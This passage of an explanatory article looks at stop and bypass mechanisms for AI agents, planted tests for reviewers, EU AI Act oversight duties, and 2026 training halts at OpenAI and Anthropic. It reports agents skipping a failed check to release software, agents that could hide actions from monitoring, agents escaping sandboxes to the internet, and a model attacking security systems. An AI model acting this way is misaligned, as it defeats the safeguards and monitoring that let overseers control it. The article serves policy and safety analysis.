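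A company that uses coding agents could apply all five parts to bypass mode. It could allow the mode only for a stated task and in an isolated environment, end it when the session ends, record every action, and require approval from someone not responsible for the deadline. The isolated environment would matter most, because it would protect the company's other systems even if the approval was a mistake.

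AI agents can also bypass stops themselves. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent tried to release software, but a preliminary check failed, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode's default rules block this. They also stop an agent from turning off logging or changing its own permission settings, which leaves such decisions to people.

A log is useful only if the agent can't avoid it. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

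### Planted tests

When real dangers are rare, a company can't tell whether its reviewers would notice one. Airport security software tests screeners by occasionally inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and recording whether they report it. The screeners then learn that it was a test.

The same method would work for permission prompts. Suppose a user answers 200 prompts a day, and 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous. The user will meet a real danger about once every 50 working days, so observing their response to 100 of them would take roughly 20 years. If the company plants four fictional dangers a day, it will have 100 results in 25 days. A user who catches 90 of the 100 probably has a true detection rate between about 83% and 94%. At five seconds each, the tests take 20 seconds a day.

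Planted tests may also keep people alert, because someone who never sees a correct stop can easily conclude that the stop is useless. If four of every 200 prompts are tests that the user should refuse, a user who has seen 50 prompts has about a 64% chance of having seen at least one test. If the employer follows up on missed tests, users who approve without reading also put themselves at risk.

Anthropic's tester study planted commands in this way and found a good deal of inattention. But each tester was given at most one, so the study can't show whether regular tests would have made them more careful.

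The tests have to closely resemble real dangers. If every planted command deletes the whole disk, users will learn to recognise that command but still approve a subtle data leak. Users may also mistake a real attack for a test. They would still refuse it, but they might not report it, and the security team would not learn about the attack.

Companies can test automatic protections in a similar way, and repeated tests don't fatigue a classifier. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their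 activity from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more difficult route exists.

Developers can also plant an opportunity to cheat and see whether a model takes it. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later gave models very difficult tasks from the same test, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Such tests measure how often a stop would be needed, which is the base rate in the decision rule.

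### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not explicitly require the stop to stay enabled, according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* with the amendments of July 2026.

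The duty is arguably implied. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use, and that this oversight covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Switching off a stop because of false alarms is foreseeable, so a provider that made this very easy might fail to meet the requirement.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and give the people who oversee the system the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. A deployer who disables a stop that the instructions require would break the law. The case against the deployer would be much weaker if the instructions do not mention the stop, or if they allow the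 deployer to disable it.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs won't show that someone disabled the stop unless the provider designed the system to record it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation addresses bypassing more directly than the AI Act does, by requiring guards that are not easy to bypass. The American standard for emergency braking goes further and forbids most off switches. A court could still read the AI Act as prohibiting a deployer from removing the only working stop, but it would have to infer this from more general duties.

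The stop button in Article 14 is also for a person to press. The article sets no maximum false-alarm rate or minimum detection rate for automatic stops. It requires that overseers can remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness alone is unlikely to help someone who has to answer hundreds of prompts a day.

One provision, which resembles voting, covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This should reduce false matches, though both people may make the same mistake if they look at the same poor image. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

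None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the duties for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Halting a whole training run

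A developer of advanced AI can also stop training a model when it finds a danger. Even a justified halt may cost the developer far more than a false alarm would. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether to stop training a model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause training if it can't control a model's capabilities |
| July and August | After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
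| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run, which it had held back for longer |
| 20 September | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models after one of them gains limited internet access |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

As with the German machine guards, correct stops also have a cost here, which the decision rule leaves out. If a correct stop costs the company the same amount c as a false one, the company gains from keeping the stop only if

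p·d·(s·H − c) > (1 − p)·f·c

When there are no false stops, f is 0 and the condition becomes s·H > c. The company will keep even a perfectly accurate stop only if the harm it expects to bear exceeds the cost of the stop, but a disaster caused by an advanced model would mostly harm other people.

Competition makes c large. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week pause.

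Anthropic's former pledge was meant to hold despite such costs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, and that it withdrew the promise when it revised its safety policy in February. Its reasoning was about the position of a single developer that pauses to put safety measures in place, and false alarms played no part. The pledge could have forced a very expensive stop, and a more accurate test for dangerous capabilities would not have changed that.

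According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI had paused part of its training by August, while Anthropic said that month that its own most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

OpenAI did stop, even though it wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It stopped again in September, little more than three weeks after restarting its largest run. Both halts followed real security failures, when the danger was hard to deny and public criticism would have made the company bear more of the harm. The halts are therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop for a warning that had not yet led to an incident.

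Making the stop less disruptive helps here too. After the July attack, OpenAI quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then decided job by job which research could resume. It gave priority to safety research and continued smaller training runs. With Control Room, OpenAI may be able to halt only the affected job next time. But if the danger lies in the model itself, every job that uses the model has to stop, and the disruption is large again.

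The rules for a controlled bypass apply to the decision to restart. OpenAI made that decision itself, although it gained from continuing. An outside evaluator with the power to delay the restart would come closer to independent approval. Three weeks after training resumed, however, METR and Redwood Research had still not verified OpenAI's fixes.

Anthropic's delay in November, by contrast, did not follow an incident. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model and better evidence that it would behave as intended. This shows that a company can decide to stop without a binding pledge. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The author accepts that some delay probably took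 place, because Anthropic also mentioned one in the documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Amodei also proposed that the whole industry wait before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic will wait 14 days, and he suggested that a law start with 60 to 90 days, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). If every competitor has to wait equally long, none loses its place, so c falls without changing the danger or the stop's accuracy. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a wait of two to three months could use up between a sixth and a half of it.
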